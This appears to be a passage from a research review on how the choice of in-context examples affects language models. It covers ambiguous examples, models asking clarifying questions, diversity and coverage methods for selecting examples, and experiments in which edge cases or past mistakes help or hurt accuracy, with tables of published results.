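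But the puzzles are well posed. The author had one rule in mind, chose the examples to convey it and kept the answer simple enough for strangers to find, so a simple rule that fits every example is almost certainly the intended one.

The shop's prompt offers no such guarantee. If none of its examples mentions store credit, further reasoning about them can't reveal whether the owner counts it as a refund. A model might guess well from what it knows about shops, but grid puzzles don't test that knowledge. Similarly, both rules for the storage folders are simple and fit the examples, but the right one depends on something the employee never wrote down.

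As models make fewer plain mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from examples that allow another reading. LeGris and colleagues worked out which rules could have produced the models' wrong answers. Among the wrong answers they could explain, 3.0% of those from gpt-oss-120b at low effort came from a rule that fitted every example, compared with 6.7% of those from the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B.

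### Rules that fit only some of the examples

People make many plain mistakes on these puzzles. LeGris and colleagues studied more than 6,000 different wrong answers from a dataset with over 1,700 participants, excluding apparent mouse slips and copied grids. For each wrong answer, they took a correct program for the puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if its output matched the person's answer to within a cell or two.

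This worked for 49% of the wrong attempts. Of those attempts, 20.9% matched a rule that fitted some of the examples but not all, like the rule about the rightmost shape. Only 1.7% matched a rule that fitted all of them, which suggests that the puzzles' examples are nearly always enough to identify the intended rule. Most of the other explained errors matched rules that fitted none of the examples, for instance because the person had carried out only part of the transformation.

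The method can't prove that anybody had a particular rule in mind, and several programs often produce the same wrong grid. It is also biased toward simple explanations, because the edits can shorten a program but can't lengthen it. LeGris and colleagues checked for this by using the same procedure to reproduce correct answers. The programs for correct answers were 5% shorter than the originals and those for errors were 19% shorter, so people's mistaken rules do seem to be simpler than the right ones.

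The order of the examples may also matter. On one half of the puzzles, 41% of the rules that fit only some of the examples worked for the first one or first few and failed later, while 17% worked for the last ones and failed earlier. People may settle on a rule early and stop checking it. Alternatively, the puzzles may tend to start with simple examples, which a simple rule would fit.

An experiment on number categories, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues model, gives clearer evidence that order matters to people because it used the same numbers in two orders. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and kept that rule when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came near the end, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

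Models made some of the same mistakes as people. Their wrong rules were also too simple, and more so when the models reasoned less. For both people and models, the most common error was to pick the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its form. The preference for rules that fit the early examples appeared in gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, but not at lower effort or in Qwen3.5-27B.

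People and models nevertheless often failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A shop owner who tries the examples on a colleague will therefore learn only a little about how a model will interpret them, and may learn more by trying them on another model.

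### Letting the model ask

If the examples fit two different tasks, the model can ask the user about an input whose correct label differs between them. The user's answer is a new labelled example, and if the question is well chosen, it shows which task the user meant.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 participants and GPT-4. The model had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. None of these has a single correct answer that a model could have learned in training. Each participant had up to five minutes to convey their preferences, in one of several ways:

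- GPT-4 invented cases, including edge cases, for the person to judge.
- GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions.
- GPT-4 asked open-ended questions.
- The person wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted.
- For articles only, the person labelled existing examples, which a program picked either at random or for variety.

GPT-4 then predicted the person's answers to new cases. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the right answers and how quickly this improved over the five minutes. By that measure, the interactive methods beat the written paragraph in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat it in all three domains, although the difference was not statistically clear for the bread question. On articles, the interactive methods, especially open-ended questions, also beat labelling existing examples. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than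 writing a paragraph, and often less so.

Email addresses are closest to the shop's problem, because the rule has many edge cases. In that domain, asking the person to judge invented cases was the only interactive method that clearly improved on the predictions GPT-4 made with no information about the person. The written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse. This may be noise, but some participants had misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in ".edu". A model that followed the written rule would have got that case wrong. The study had only 20 to 30 people for each method in each domain, too few to rank the methods precisely.

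GPT-4 was simply prompted to ask informative questions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system instead has a language model suggest several questions, calculates the expected information gain of each, and asks the one with the highest. The policy question was the best choice among the shop's messages by the same measure.

They tested the method in a simulated shopping task, where an assistant asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. The method chose more informative questions and was more likely to find the right product than a language model that was just told to ask good questions, or one that reasoned before each question. The advantage may be smaller with newer models, because the ones Filbry and colleagues tested could calculate such probabilities almost exactly when they reasoned.

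The shopping assistant also started with a complete list of products that always included the right one. Nobody has such a list of the rules a shop might want, so a model will ask about store credit only if it has already considered a rule that treats store credit differently.

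## Controlled experiments: diversity and coverage

Someone with a large pool of labelled examples doesn't need the model to generate questions, but still has to choose a few examples for the prompt. The usual method is similarity search, which Mishra and colleagues used to select the examples nearest to each query. It doesn't compare the candidates with one another, so it can fill the prompt with near-duplicates. For the query "The lamp never came, please send my money back", it might select eight other refund requests for missing lamps, which together would teach the model little more than one would.

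The problem can be worse with images. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) uses one collection of about 10,000 images, all made by distorting 81 photographs in 25 ways at five levels. The closest matches to one of these images could all be versions of the same photograph.

### Three ways to choose a varied set

Maximal marginal relevance, which dates from 1998 and was first a way to reorder search results, picks examples one at a time. It rewards a candidate for being similar to the query and penalises it for being similar to an example already chosen:

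```
score(candidate)  =  α × (similarity to the query)
                     −  (1 − α) × (highest similarity to any example chosen so far)
```

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives ordinary similarity search. In *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) retrieve three times as many candidates as they need, then use the formula to choose among them.

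Suppose the shop's first pick for the lamp query is "My lamp never arrived, I want my money back". The table shows how three candidates for the second place would score, using invented similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to first pick | Score, α = 0.9 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lamp never came, refund me please" | 0.93 | 0.96 | **0.74** | −0.02 | −0.77 |
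| "The lamp never came, can you send another?" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | **0.05** | −0.55 |
| "Thanks, it arrived on time" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.00 | **−0.24** |

The formula selects the near-duplicate at α = 0.9 and an irrelevant message at α = 0.1. At the middle setting it selects the request for a replacement lamp, which is the most useful of the three because its label is "other". That result is partly luck, since the formula doesn't use labels.

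A determinantal point process scores whole sets of examples. *MetaMoE* (2026) explains that it treats each example as an arrow and chooses a set with probability proportional to the squared volume of the shape its arrows span. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction span little area, so near-duplicates rarely appear together. For two arrows of length 1 with similarity s, the squared area is 1 − s². Combined with the first pick, the second refund request gives 0.08, the replacement request 0.51 and the thank-you message 0.91. To keep irrelevant messages out, the method can make the arrows of relevant examples longer. If the length of each candidate's arrow is its similarity to the query, the three figures become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08, and the replacement request has the highest score.

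Neither method considers what the answer requires. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, addressed this for tasks in which a model translates a request into a formal query. To translate "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", for instance, it needs one command for booking a meeting and another for looking up a supervisor. Their method works as follows:

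1. A smaller model, trained on the pool, drafts the formal query. The draft may be wrong as a whole but still contain many of the right parts.
2. A program lists the parts of the draft, from large combinations of commands down to single ones.
3. Starting with the largest part, it adds the example most similar to the request among those that contain that part.
4. It crosses off every part that the new example contains, removes examples with the same structure from the pool, and moves on to the next uncovered part until the prompt is full.

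This resembles the set cover problem that Goldman and Kearns found in teaching, except that the examples here cover parts of an answer instead of ruling out rival rules. In a simpler version, the examples cover the words of the request, so no draft is needed.

### Requests that combine known parts in new ways

Levy and colleagues tested these methods on questions about US geography, calendar requests and an artificial language. In eight tests, the queries needed combinations that the pool lacked or hardly contained. OpenAI's Codex got 24 examples per prompt, and an answer counted only if the whole formal query was right. The figures are percentages:

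| Test | Random | Similarity | Words covered | Determinantal | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, new templates | 49.7 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| Geography, new combinations | 42.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| Geography, longer queries | 30.7 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Calendar, 0 mixed examples in pool | 1.3 | 17.0 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| Calendar, 8 mixed examples | 0.3 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
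| Calendar, 16 mixed examples | 0.7 | 35.7 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Calendar, 32 mixed examples | 2.0 | 50.3 | 69.7 | 59.7 | 73.5 |
| Artificial language | 69.4 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 64.4 |

All three diversity methods beat similarity search in seven of the eight tests, by up to 23 points. In the eighth, the pool had no examples that combined event booking with questions about who works for whom, though every query in the calendar tests did. The drafting model got every answer wrong, so choosing examples to cover the parts of its drafts did not help. The other two methods still doubled the score of similarity search.

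The comparison also separates diversity from coverage. With eight mixed calendar examples in the pool, the determinantal method chose sets with more distinct parts than the coverage method (4,212 against 3,647). But its sets contained only 76.1% of the parts needed for the right answer, compared with 86.8% for the coverage method, and it scored 9 points lower. Random selection did far worse on the calendar requests, where varied but irrelevant examples barely helped.

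When the queries resembled the pool, covering parts gained only 2.4 points over similarity search on geography and 4.3 on the calendar, and the determinantal method lost 2.4 points on the calendar. The examples also had to convey more than usual, because Codex had to learn the commands of an unfamiliar formal language from them. The shop's answer is a single label with no parts to cover, so its examples can only cover different kinds of message.

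### One fixed set or a new set for each query

The methods above select new examples for each query. A handwritten prompt uses the same examples for every query, so they must cover everything that might arrive. Su and colleagues (2022) developed a method for choosing a varied, fixed set before anyone has labelled the examples. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) retrieved a new set for each query, choosing examples that together cover the query's words.

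Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, compared the two approaches on requests to automated assistants. Their own addition is a coverage bonus. It groups the pool into clusters of similar requests and favours sets that touch many clusters, using a statistical method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. The table gives accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and ten examples:

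| Selection | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set, Su and colleagues' method | 51.8% | 70.3% | 60.9% |
| The same with the coverage bonus | 54.3% | 74.4% | 67.1% |
| New set per query, determinantal | 83.1% | 75.5% | 79.1% |
| The same with the coverage bonus | 83.1% | 77.5% | 79.4% |

BANKING77 has 77 kinds of request, so ten fixed examples leave out at least 67. This explains why coverage helps the fixed set more and why the fixed set still stays so far behind. A task with two labels, like the shop's, doesn't have this problem.

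The choice of a fixed set of examples matters even for tasks without dozens of labels. In *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), models extracted fields from scanned forms after seeing three examples. Sets of simple documents did worse on average than representative sets, but using more complex documents didn't steadily improve results.

A user can combine the two approaches in a long prompt. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models up to 200 examples. They picked the 20 closest to each query and kept the rest the same for every query. To make the fixed examples diverse, they sorted the queries into clusters and took the examples nearest to each cluster's centre. Because a computer can process the fixed part once and reuse the result, the method cut computation by up to a factor of ten compared with a fresh search for all the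 examples. It also matched or beat the best alternative.

The choice of examples also matters less as the number of examples grows. When Golchin and colleagues had Gemini sort questions into 50 categories, performance with examples chosen by similarity search hardly improved after 50 examples, while performance with random examples was still catching up at 200. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, found that the performance gap between retrieved and random examples began to narrow at about 32 examples.

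### Harder tasks and harder queries

Xiao, Zhao and Huang's study of diversity compares four ways to select examples for each query:

- Random selection.
- Similarity search.
- Similarity search in a thinned pool, which contains only 100 examples, chosen to be unlike one another.
- A balanced method much like maximal marginal relevance, except that it penalises a candidate's average similarity to the chosen examples instead of the highest.

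With four examples, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored:

| Task | Random | Similarity | Thinned pool | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.3% | 94.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
| Geography queries (GeoQuery) | 12.5% | 62.8% | 33.8% | 71.1% |

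Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks. The geography result supports this and agrees with Levy and colleagues. On GSM8K, however, the four methods score within half a point of one another. On SQuAD, the balanced method is no better than similarity search, and the methods that do well give the least weight to similarity to the query.

They also split the queries of two tasks by difficulty, counting a query as hard if a model fine-tuned on the task got it wrong without examples. On GeoQuery, the balanced method scored 5.1 points higher than similarity search on easy queries and 10.7 points higher on hard ones, averaged over two models. But similarity search made far more mistakes on the hard queries, which left more room to improve. The balanced method removed 21% of its mistakes on easy queries and 22 to 25% on hard ones, so difficulty made little difference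 by that measure. On SQuAD, the balanced method scored 0.9 points lower than similarity search on easy queries and 2.2 points higher on hard ones.

Xiao and colleagues also tested examples from a different source than the queries. When the examples came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the queries, similarity search averaged 48.7% over eight set-ups and the thinned pool averaged 46.7%. When they came from another collection, similarity search averaged 47.3% and the thinned pool 48.2%, a small advantage for the thinned pool. (The published averages are higher because Xiao and colleagues divided the sum of the eight results by six.) A close match probably helps less when the whole pool is somewhat unlike the query, but that explains only about half of the change, because the thinned pool also did better with examples from the other collection than with examples from the queries'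 own.

### Is there a benefit beyond coverage?

Xiao and colleagues argue that diversity also helps in ways that coverage can't explain. Part of their evidence is that random examples beat similar ones on SQuAD, although random selection doesn't aim for coverage. But most of this gap already appears with a single example, which can't be diverse. Llama scored 68.6% with one random example and 67.0% with the nearest one, so the nearest passage must do some harm of its own. Xiao and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text in the passages is the cause. This fits their finding that similarity search improved more than the thinned pool did when they used DeepSeek-R1 to remove that text. The harm is a reason to distrust similarity on this task, but it isn't evidence that variety among the examples helps.

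Their second argument is a theorem about a simplified task. Each input either has or lacks certain features, and the answer is the sum of the values of the features it has. The model sees two examples, which don't determine every value, so it is assumed to choose the values that fit both examples and have the smallest sum of squares. Small networks trained on such problems behave this way.

To illustrate the theorem with orders from the shop, suppose a customer wants the price of a lamp, a vase and a clock. Every item costs £5, but the model isn't given this information. Each example is an order for two of these items and one other item, with a total of £15.

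| Two example orders | Values the model infers | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, vase, wrapping / lamp, clock, wrapping | Lamp and wrapping £6 each, vase and clock £3 each | £12 |
| Lamp, vase, wrapping / lamp, clock, card | Lamp £7.50, all others £3.75 each | £15 |
| Lamp, vase, wrapping / lamp, vase, card | Lamp and vase £6 each, wrapping and card £3 each, clock £0 | £12 |

The first two pairs both cover the lamp, the vase and the clock. In the first pair, wrapping happens to appear in both orders, so the model attributes too much of the price to it. Varying the extra item breaks up this coincidence, which makes diversity useful here beyond coverage. If prices vary at random, the average squared error is about 2.5 times as large for the first pair as for the second. A similar coincidence occurs in Tamkin and colleagues' storage folders, where both examples involved people with Japanese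 names.

The theorem is weaker evidence for this benefit than it seems, because similarity search can leave a feature of the query uncovered. Xiao and colleagues state that it covers every feature in this set-up, which would mean that the whole gain came from varying the extras. But the third pair of orders leaves out the clock, and both of its orders are as similar to the query as those in the other pairs, so similarity search can choose it unless something else breaks the tie. In the smallest case that the theorem allows, with one copy of each possible example and ties broken at random, 7 of the 17 possible second picks give the larger error. Five of those seven leave a feature uncovered, so most of the gain in this case comes from coverage.

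### Covering topics

Most labelling tasks have no commands to cover, but their examples can still cover a range of topics. Kapuriya and colleagues used maximal marginal relevance to choose examples on varied topics for four classification tasks, with three models and two measures of similarity. The method did at least as well as similarity search in 17 of the 24 combinations. Relative changes in F1 ranged from a 4.2% fall to a 9.7% rise.

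These figures are noisy. One set-up shows an apparent gain of 2.7% with only one example, even though the formula then picks the same example as similarity search. Only seven of the 24 changes were larger, and one of those was a loss. The gains mostly came with seven or more examples and α of at least 0.5, so moderate diversity in a longer prompt seems the safest choice.

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, instead estimate which topics a query needs. Their method, TopicK, scores each candidate by adding up over all topics:

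```
score  =  sum over topics of   (how much the query needs the topic × how much the example covers it)
                               / (how well the model already knows the topic)
```

The last term comes from the model's accuracy on that topic without examples. After each pick, TopicK counts only the new coverage that another example would add. For a question about what to call animals that mainly eat plants, the first example was about carnivores. Another method chose a second example about carnivores, while TopicK chose one about herbivores and then one about omnivores.

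With five examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question rose from 82.5% with similarity search to 86.5% with TopicK. On common-sense questions, it rose from 69.2% to 70.9%. Kweon and colleagues also tested TopicK with and without its coverage rule on a small Llama model. Without the rule, each example was chosen independently, and scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points on three tasks.

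Some of these gains come from facts in the examples rather than from conveying the task. A varied set of quiz questions can supply useful facts even when the model already understands that it has to answer a quiz question. The herbivore example, for instance, includes the fact that herbivores eat plants, which nearly answers the query. The shop can't expect this help if its difficulty is deciding what counts as a "refund request".

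### When the nearest examples are better

Similarity search won clearly on film reviews, where a few words often decide the sentiment. The closest reviews are likely to use similar words and have the same label, so replacing some of them with more distant reviews removes useful evidence. Mishra and colleagues' result on party platforms, where the nearest examples beat two from every category, fits this pattern, as do Lee and colleagues' results on image ratings. Lee and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to choose examples that improved a model's estimates, and it learned to balance similarity with variety. It beat similarity search on factual ratings, but similarity search remained best for subjective ones, such as how attractive a face is. Lee and colleagues suggest that one similar image is often a good enough anchor for a subjective rating, while a factual scale needs examples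 from across its range.

The difference seems to be whether one close example can determine the answer. If it can, similar examples help confirm it, and diversity mostly adds distractions. If the answer combines parts that no single example contains, as in the calendar requests, near-duplicates take up space that could go to examples of the missing parts. *UniICL* (2026) reports results consistent with this for models that handle both text and images. Removing the diversity step was enough to hurt image generation, whereas image understanding depended less on the choice of examples. Swapping one diversity rule for another made little difference.

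Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and many have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues found that the gains from diversity shrank little as models grew, but they tested only two tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Current models may also need fewer examples to learn a formal language, which would reduce the gain from diversity on the tasks where it was largest.

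Diversity may matter most for rare categories, where nearest examples worked badly on Mishra and colleagues' protest reports. Xin and colleagues' bonus steers selection towards small clusters, but they report accuracy over all queries, which can rise even if accuracy on rare categories does not. Another option is to give every label the same number of examples, but in *EdgeLM* (2026) examples from near the border between labels worked better than such balanced sets.

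## Controlled experiments: edge cases that help and edge cases that mislead

In theory, edge cases can either clarify a task or make strange inputs seem normal, and experiments have found both effects. A few difficult examples greatly raised accuracy in some experiments, while in others correctly labelled examples made a model perform worse than it did with no examples.

### Contrasting neighbours and past mistakes

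The method in *EdgeLM* picks new examples for each query from a labelled pool, in two ways:

1. It looks among the examples most similar to the query for ones with different labels. If the very nearest all share a label, it swaps some of them for slightly more distant examples with another label.
2. It looks for similar examples that the model has got wrong. The researchers first run the model on the whole pool without examples and store its mistakes. In the prompt, each mistake appears with the model's old answer, introduced as "A tempting but WRONG answer", followed by the right one.

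For the message "The lamp has a crack, I'm disappointed", the first search might find two complaints about broken lamps, only one of which asks for a refund. The second search might find "Worst lamp I ever bought", if the model had once labelled it "refund request".

The researchers tested five models on five tasks that come up when people clean tables of data, with three datasets for each task. The model had to spot a corrupted cell (such as the city "birminghxm"), decide whether two records describe the same thing, decide whether two columns hold the same kind of information, fill in a missing value, or pick out anomalous records, here attacks in logs of network traffic. Every prompt had five examples. The table gives F1 for two of the models, with examples chosen to balance the labels, by similarity search, or by the new method:

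| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: balanced | Similar | Edge cases | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite: balanced | Similar | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted cells | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.388 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.834 |
| Matching records | 0.658 | 0.738 | 0.772 | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.871 |
| Matching columns | 0.820 | 0.888 | 0.896 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Missing values | 0.543 | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.728 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
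| Anomalies | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.840 | 0.803 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

The edge cases did better than the balanced examples in all 25 model-task pairings, and better than every other method in 22. In two of the other three, they fell short by 0.005. In the third, filling in missing values with Mistral-Nemo, random examples did better by 0.022.

The average gain over similarity search across the tasks was 0.066 to 0.075 for the three smaller open models and about 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Much of this difference is because Gemini had less room to improve. On anomalies, the edge cases closed 57% of the gap between Qwen's score and a perfect one, and 47% of Gemini's much smaller gap.

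Rare labels remained a problem. In one dataset of hospital records, only about 2.5% of the cells contained errors, typically a single wrong letter. Nearly all of a cell's nearest neighbours were clean, so searching them for a contrasting label seldom found one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.221 on this dataset with balanced examples and no more than 0.170 with any mixture of the two kinds of edge case.

### How much the mistakes contribute

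To test whether both searches were useful, the researchers filled the prompt with the results of one search at a time. Each beat random examples on all five tasks. Similarity search is a better baseline, because it also beats random examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search for contrasting labels did no better on average than similarity search. Both averaged 0.667 over the fifteen datasets, and their scores were identical to three decimal places on ten of them. Presumably the five nearest examples often included both labels already, or there were no examples with another label nearby.

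The gain over similarity search therefore came with the corrected mistakes, and it depended on how many of the five examples they made up. These are Llama-3.1-8B's F1 scores, averaged over the datasets:

| Corrected mistakes among five examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.671 |

One corrected mistake was enough for about four-fifths of the largest gain, and a prompt with nothing else lost almost all of it.

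A corrected mistake, unlike an ordinary example, is a hard case and shows the model's wrong answer. *EdgeLM* doesn't include a version that hides the wrong answer, so we can't tell from its results which of these differences matters.

In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 classification datasets. Each prompt contained eight random examples, and they varied how many of the eight the model had previously got wrong. When the prompt showed only the correct labels, a larger share of these hard examples brought no significant gain, and some models did slightly worse.

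Showing the wrong labels as well lowered performance much more. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 fell from 91.6% with no mistakes in the prompt to 12.9% when all eight examples were corrected mistakes. A score so far below 50% on a two-label task means that the model was reversing answers it had got right. The prompt also included the model's first answer to the query, and the first answers in all eight examples had been wrong. The rule "change the first answer" therefore fitted every example, and the model seems to have inferred it.

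The prompts in *EdgeLM* don't include a first answer with the query, so they avoid this problem. Still, the result gives no reason to credit the improvement to the displayed mistakes. Evidence from worked solutions is mixed. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that adding wrong solutions next to correct ones lowered accuracy, whereas *No Need for Explanations* (2025) reports that models can learn from a wrong solution followed by a right one.

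A model's past mistakes may be more useful as examples when they resemble its first answer to the new query. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They stored each model's past mistakes, took its first answer to a new query, and retrieved the mistakes in which it had wrongly given a similar answer. On questions that need outside knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% with similar images alone, 42.9% with random past mistakes added, and 47.8% with matching ones added.

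This works because models repeat their mistakes. In a task of naming bird species, 94% of the mistakes on new photographs mixed up two species that had already been mixed up in the labelled pool.

Zhao and Yu also found that hard examples weren't better in general. They compared easy photographs, which the model could identify, with hard ones, which it couldn't, in cases where the pool had at least four of each for the correct species. Retrieving only from the easy photographs gave 92.4% accuracy, while retrieving only from the hard ones gave 83.3%. But the model had failed on every photograph of 77 of the 200 species, so for those species the hard photographs were the only examples of the right answer.

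### Asking the model which labels are plausible

A case can be borderline even if the model labels it correctly. Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *MarginSel*, looked for such cases by asking the model to list every label that might apply to the query and to each text in the labelled pool. They then chose examples with exactly the same list as the query. If the model lists both "refund request" and "other" for the message about the cracked lamp, the method picks other messages that were given the same two labels.

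The experiments covered four models and three tasks with five labels each, using 2 to 10 examples, for a total of 60 comparisons. The "hard" examples beat random ones in 49 comparisons but beat similarity search in only 15. Mixing them with some similar examples raised the number of wins over similarity search to 37. The best mixture is unclear because, for two of the models, the published results give the share of hard examples as 90% in one place and 10% in another.

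Borderline cases probably did not produce the clearest gains either. The mixture did best on medical abstracts, where it beat similarity search in 19 of 20 comparisons. Yet Mistral-7B listed only one plausible label for 82% of those texts. For such a text, the method selects examples that the model would also place only in that category, so they are not borderline. On accounts of distorted thinking, such as assuming one knows what others think, the model listed several labels for 96% of the texts, and the mixture did better than similarity search in 12 of 20 comparisons. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, it did better in 6.

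### Correct examples that lower accuracy

The previous experiments mostly chose hard examples because they resembled the query. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, instead put unusual examples in the prompt regardless of the query. They began with 32 ordinary film reviews and replaced some with edited versions with the opposite meaning, changing the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive but becomes negative when "can" is changed to "can't". Each example came with an instruction naming the task and the two allowed answers.

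The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 random choices of which examples to replace. In the last column, irrelevant statements such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all the reviews.

| Model | No examples | 0 of 32 unusual | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
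| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% without any examples but did little better than guessing with 32 unusual ones. The scores of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed.

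The irrelevant statements test whether the unusual reviews lower scores simply by disrupting the prompt. Llama-2-7B scored 99.1% with 24 irrelevant statements and 80.3% with 24 unusual reviews, so disruption explains very little of the drop in score caused by the unusual reviews. When no ordinary reviews remain, it may explain about a third of the drop.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations may teach the model to look for reversals that ordinary reviews don't contain. The review "I can't say this film is wonderful" fits both the rule "judge the meaning" and the rule "answer the opposite of what the emotional words suggest". If all the examples are like this, either rule could be the intended one. Including ordinary reviews would rule out the second.

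Ordinary reviews have the opposite weakness, because they also fit the rule "go by the emotional words". Qiu and colleagues tested the same prompts on unusual queries, and these are the averages for all fifteen of their models:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary queries | Unusual queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 77.8% |
| 32 ordinary | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| 24 ordinary, 8 unusual | 99.4% | 71.7% |
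| 16 ordinary, 16 unusual | 98.9% | 73.0% |
| 8 ordinary, 24 unusual | 96.7% | 74.9% |
| 32 unusual | 90.6% | 79.0% |

Ordinary examples alone gained about one point on ordinary queries and lost 17 on unusual ones. Replacing a quarter of them with unusual reviews recovered 11 of those 17 points and lost 0.3 points on ordinary queries. That trade is good for a shop that receives mostly ordinary messages but must not misread the unusual ones.

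The averages don't show how much the models differed. Eight unusual examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on unusual queries from 37.3% to 85.2%, and thirteen of the fifteen models improved. The smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models did worse on unusual queries the more unusual examples they were given. The smallest Qwen3.5 fell from 39.2% with ordinary examples to 15.8% with 32 unusual ones. Neither reading of the examples explains this drop, since a model following either one would answer a negated query correctly.

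The ordinary queries were also very easy. Eight of the models got every one right without examples, so adding examples could not raise their scores. Each model had to answer immediately with a single label, and reasoning first might have prevented some of the errors.

### Where the unusual examples go

Qiu and colleagues also placed the unusual reviews in a block at the start, middle or end of the prompt. With 24 of the 32 examples replaced, accuracy on ordinary queries was:

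| Model | Random positions | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.2% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.0% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

They concluded that smaller models are especially sensitive to unusual examples near the query. This fits Llama-2-7B, which did worst with the unusual examples at the end when 8, 16 or 28 examples were replaced. But Llama-3.1-8B did best with them at the end and worst with them at the start.

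No single position was safest for every model, and some of the differences may be noise. Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% here with 24 random replacements but 80.3% in the main experiment, which used the same number. When only 8 examples were unusual, their position changed these models' scores by at most about two points, so a user who adds a few edge cases to a long prompt probably doesn't need to worry much about where they go.

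### Distracting facts in logic and arithmetic

In two further tests, the unusual examples kept their original answers and worked reasoning. Qiu and colleagues made logic puzzles harder to read by adding irrelevant facts and shuffling the premises. A puzzle about Alice, a famous musician, might also mention that Bob is one. They added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are.

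The logic prompts had eight examples. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No examples | 0 of 8 cluttered | 2 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

The losses on the puzzles were much smaller than on film reviews, perhaps because the worked reasoning showed which facts to use. Even with every example cluttered, Qwen2.5-14B scored 11 points higher than with no examples. On the easiest puzzles, the clutter made almost no difference to any model.

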